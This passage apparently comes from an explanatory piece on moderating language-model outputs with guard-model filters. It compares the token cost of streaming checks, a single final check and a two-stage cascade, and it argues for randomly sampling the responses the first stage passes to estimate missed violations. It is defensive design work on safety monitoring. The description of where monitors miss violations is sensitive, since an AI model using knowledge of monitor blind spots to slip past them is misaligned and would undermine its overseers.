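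Checking every response at the end may also take less compute than it sounds. With a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token response, a filter with NeMo's default windows processes 7,450 tokens if it rereads the prompt each time. One final check with the same guard model adds 2,500 tokens, about a third more. A cascade saves much more when the second stage is a large reasoning model or a person.

The cascade may raise fewer false alarms than checking everything. If the second stage gives the same verdict on a response in either scheme, checking everything would also flag every response that the cascade flags. The cascade therefore can't raise more false alarms, but it also can't catch a violation that checking everything would miss.

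An operator who chooses the cascade should still check a random sample of the responses that the first stage doesn't forward. In the example, there are 90,000 of these, including 60 violations. Checking 9,000 at random would catch five or six violations, which would improve recall only slightly but give a rough estimate of how many the first stage misses. Without the sample, the operator would know that the cascade had caught 36 violations but not whether the total was 40 or 100.
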